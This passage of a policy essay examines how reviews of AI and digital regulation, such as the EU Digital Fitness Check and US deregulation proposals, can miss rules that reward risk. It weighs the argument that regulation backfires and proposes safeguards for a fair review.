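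| EU Digital Fitness Check | How digital rules interact, what they cost businesses, and how well they support competitiveness, values and rights | Not directly, but conflicts between rules are within its scope |

A review of regulatory burdens can unintentionally help safety. Testing models is an AI activity, so a researcher could have told the science office that computer-crime law deterred her from doing it. The office also suggested official guidance for unclear rules, which is often the best way to keep them from deterring lawful work.

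But a review of burdens will usually miss rules that reward risk. Under the earlier inequality, a company takes a safety step when r + m > c + p. Companies will readily complain about a rule that raises the cost of the step (c) or adds a penalty for it (p). They have much less reason to complain about a rule that lowers r, the liability they avoid by being careful. For example, a developer with immunity from lawsuits would not report that immunity as a barrier.

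Removing a burden can create a perverse incentive. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), the White House also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. Developers can't control everything their users do, which is a fair reason to limit their responsibility. But barring these penalties would lower r even for a developer that could have prevented the misuse.

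Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI developers apply to have federal rules that impede their work waived or changed. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. A waiver could exempt a useful safety test from an outdated rule, but it could also lift the rule that made a developer careful. Officials would have to check for both effects before granting one.

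The EU began its own two-stage review in November 2025. The first stage was the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that included the later dates for high-risk AI systems. *The European Commission's Digital Package* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that the Commission's stated aim for the package was to "boost tech competitiveness and save money for EU businesses". Some of the proposed changes could still help safety. For example, simpler reporting of cybersecurity incidents could lead companies to report sooner.

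The second stage, the Digital Fitness Check, is broader. According to the Commission's description, reprinted in Europalov's *Digital egnethetskontroll*, it covers how well the rules support "values and fundamental rights" as well as competitiveness, and how the rules interact. Someone could therefore use it to report that privacy law makes companies delete evidence of misuse. The consultation closed in March 2026 with slightly under 200 submissions, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The Digital Markets Act review drew more than 450.

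### The argument that AI regulation will backfire

Some critics think the problem extends beyond a few badly aimed rules to the incentives of governments themselves. Tabarrok (2024), in the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments will probably make AI more dangerous, even if they regulate it in the name of safety. On this view, politicians have little reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election, but they have strong reasons to build AI weapons and protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders. Tabarrok compares AI to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power while racing to build bombs.

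Tabarrok also thinks that safety campaigners could get the laws they want without improving safety. In the 1970s environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He says the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment slows the switch to cleaner energy.

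Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but support it because they expect a worse result without it, as a surgeon might operate on a patient who would probably die otherwise. He favours specific rules, such as making developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, over more regulation in general. Richard Ngo, another commenter, had seen little written analysis of how companies might capture AI regulation and make it harmful, and he worried that governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

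Another reader pointed out that companies also think in the short term. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell an asset for. A farmer about to retire won't ruin his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good reply about harm to the farm itself, but if the farmer's pesticides poison a river, the buyer may not pay any less. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would also fall on people who don't own the company. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned too, but doubts that governments can improve them.

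*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, another post from the same community, illustrates the general argument with four short stories. In the first, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's dangerous capabilities, but her manager makes her improve its recognition of people with facial tattoos instead, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In the second, officials give defence contractors the computing power they ask for but refuse a request for harmless safety research. In the third, a near-total American ban moves AI research to less careful countries. In the fourth, a licensing law for large models wipes out their open-source competitors and makes a few companies enormously powerful.

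The post presents the stories as illustrations of patterns, not as forecasts, and each pattern is plausible. But showing that a regulation backfired also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Alice had already spent two months looking for dangers without finding any, and her manager's boss was getting impatient. Without a regulator, the manager might have released the model sooner. The regulation makes things worse only if Alice would have found and fixed something important in the time she spent on faces.

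Readers raised a similar objection to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*. The post predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as small improvements on old ones to avoid costly certification, as Boeing did with its 737 MAX. One reader replied that air travel is extremely safe overall, even though flawed regulators approved the MAX. Others thought that even bad regulation would slow AI down, giving people more time to make it safe. This second argument holds only if regulation also slows the most dangerous projects, which Tabarrok expects governments to protect.

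*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a middle position in which the government avoids overregulating AI for now but builds its ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This would answer part of Tabarrok's objection, because incompetence is easier to fix than politicians' short-term interests.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer writes that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that made more meritocratic choices than people did, because the legal risk was too high. He concludes that rules against discrimination are increasing it. It is plausible that algorithms carry more legal risk, since they leave records that a rejected applicant can use in court, while a manager's hunch may leave none. But an algorithm that picks better workers on average could still treat one group unfairly. Researchers could test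 Fryer's conclusion with a difference-in-differences study of whom these companies hired before and after dropping the algorithms.

### Hirschman's warning about perversity

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform have made this kind of argument for centuries. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he called it the "perversity thesis", the claim that an attempt to improve society will worsen the problem it targets. Critics made that claim about the French Revolution, giving more people the vote, and aid to the poor. Hirschman suspected that many of them liked the argument because it let them oppose a reform without opposing its goal.

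But a claim that people make out of habit can still be true in a particular case. Hirschman accepted that some reforms have perverse effects. The owners who cut down pines before woodpeckers could arrive did destroy habitat, whatever people's motives for citing the case.

His observation does show why the claim is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 10 of every 100 reforms backfire, and opponents predict a backfire for 90 percent of reforms, whether or not one will happen. They will be right about 9 reforms and wrong about 81, so a reform they say will backfire has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the same as before the prediction. To learn more, an auditor has to look at the rule and at how people respond to it.

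Hirschman also found bad habits among reformers, who often claim disaster will follow unless society acts at once. Kokotajlo's reply to Tabarrok has this form, but it could still be true. The auditor should ask both sides for evidence about a specific rule. Listing famous failures wouldn't settle the matter, because people remember those cases for going wrong.

### Who gains from a review?

Companies that want fewer rules have an interest in what a review finds. Meta (2026) told the Commission that regulation is a primary cause of Europe's digital decline, citing a fall in Europe's share of the technology sector's global stock-market value from 30 percent in 2000 to 7 percent. That figure is weak evidence for the claim, because most of the major EU digital rules date from 2016 or later and much of the fall may have come before them. Europe's share also falls whenever American companies grow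 faster than European ones.

Groups without Meta's stake also disagree about what the review should do. The civil-liberties group Liberties (2026) argues that fundamental rights are not "red tape" and wants the EU to enforce its existing laws before changing them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally wary of regulation, wants officials to test whether the rules achieve their aims at the lowest effective cost. It argued in its 2025 response to the American request for information that existing laws already deal with most harms from AI. A review should test that claim too, since it concerns how well existing rules work.

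Leading companies may also want rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American officials about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. These models are cheaper, and Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that models with downloadable weights were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the American companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". The warnings may still be right, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

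A company's position doesn't reveal its motive. When the White House proposed overriding state AI laws, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz praised the plan, while the head of a group backed by Anthropic attacked it, according to *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic may want rules that smaller companies can't afford, or it may want to be safe. A reviewer can check what a state law does without deciding which is true.

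Agencies have interests too. An official who reports that her agency's rule has failed may lose part of her budget or her job, and if she wrote the rule, she probably believes in it. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, also judged the act a success. It had some evidence, such as smaller browsers gaining users after phones began offering a choice of browser. But the same finding would be more credible from a reviewer who had nothing to lose by reaching the opposite one.

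### Safeguards for a fair review

A review of AI rules could easily become a list of complaints that supports whatever its sponsors already wanted. Five safeguards would make this less likely, although no government appears to have tested them together on AI rules.

Reviewers should write down their predictions before they look at the evidence, as in step 5 of the earlier procedure. Otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm their theory. If developers test less after a law takes effect, a critic can say that the law discouraged testing, and if they test more, he can say that the testing is only for show. There is some evidence from medicine that committing in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a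 significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed too, but many of the earlier successes probably depended on choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

Reviewers should search as hard for rules that help as for rules that harm. A list of harmful rules can be accurate and still mislead if nobody looked for the helpful ones. The White House science office could have fixed much of this by adding two questions to its six, asking which rules reward developers for taking risks and which make them more careful. It would also have needed to ask people other than developers, such as insurers, accident victims and outside researchers.

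Before recommending repeal, reviewers should estimate what would be lost. Suppose lawyers cancel 10 safety tests a year because of a rule, but developers run 50 others only because the same rule requires them. Repeal would restore 10 tests and lose 50, but a reviewer who counted only the cancelled tests would recommend it. The estimate should also include losses unrelated to AI safety, such as compensation for injured people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to win an AI race. To make the estimate, someone who holds this belief would have to say how much safety the country gives up and what it gets in return.

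The people who write the findings should have no stake in them. This is difficult in AI, because the companies know the most about their own models. Stanford HAI warns of a "dangerous dynamic" in which legislators depend on a few self-interested companies for information about risks. It recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, so that officials have their own information about risks and can check what companies tell them. A body like the GAO could run the review, because it doesn't write the rules it examines. Companies, agencies and campaigners would still give evidence but would not decide what it meant. If the GAO lacked technical knowledge, it could hire experts with opposing views and publish those experts' financial interests.

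Finally, reviewers should publish the cases where they find no effect. Suppose they test 40 rules that make no difference to safety, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. They should expect about two false alarms. If they publish only those two, readers will see two apparently harmful rules and never learn about the other 38.

Selective reporting made antidepressant trials look more successful than they were. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the results of 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to what appeared in journals. Researchers published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator judged positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly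 every trial had succeeded. Similarly, a legislator who reads only about rules that backfired could overestimate how often rules backfire and repeal one that was doing no harm.
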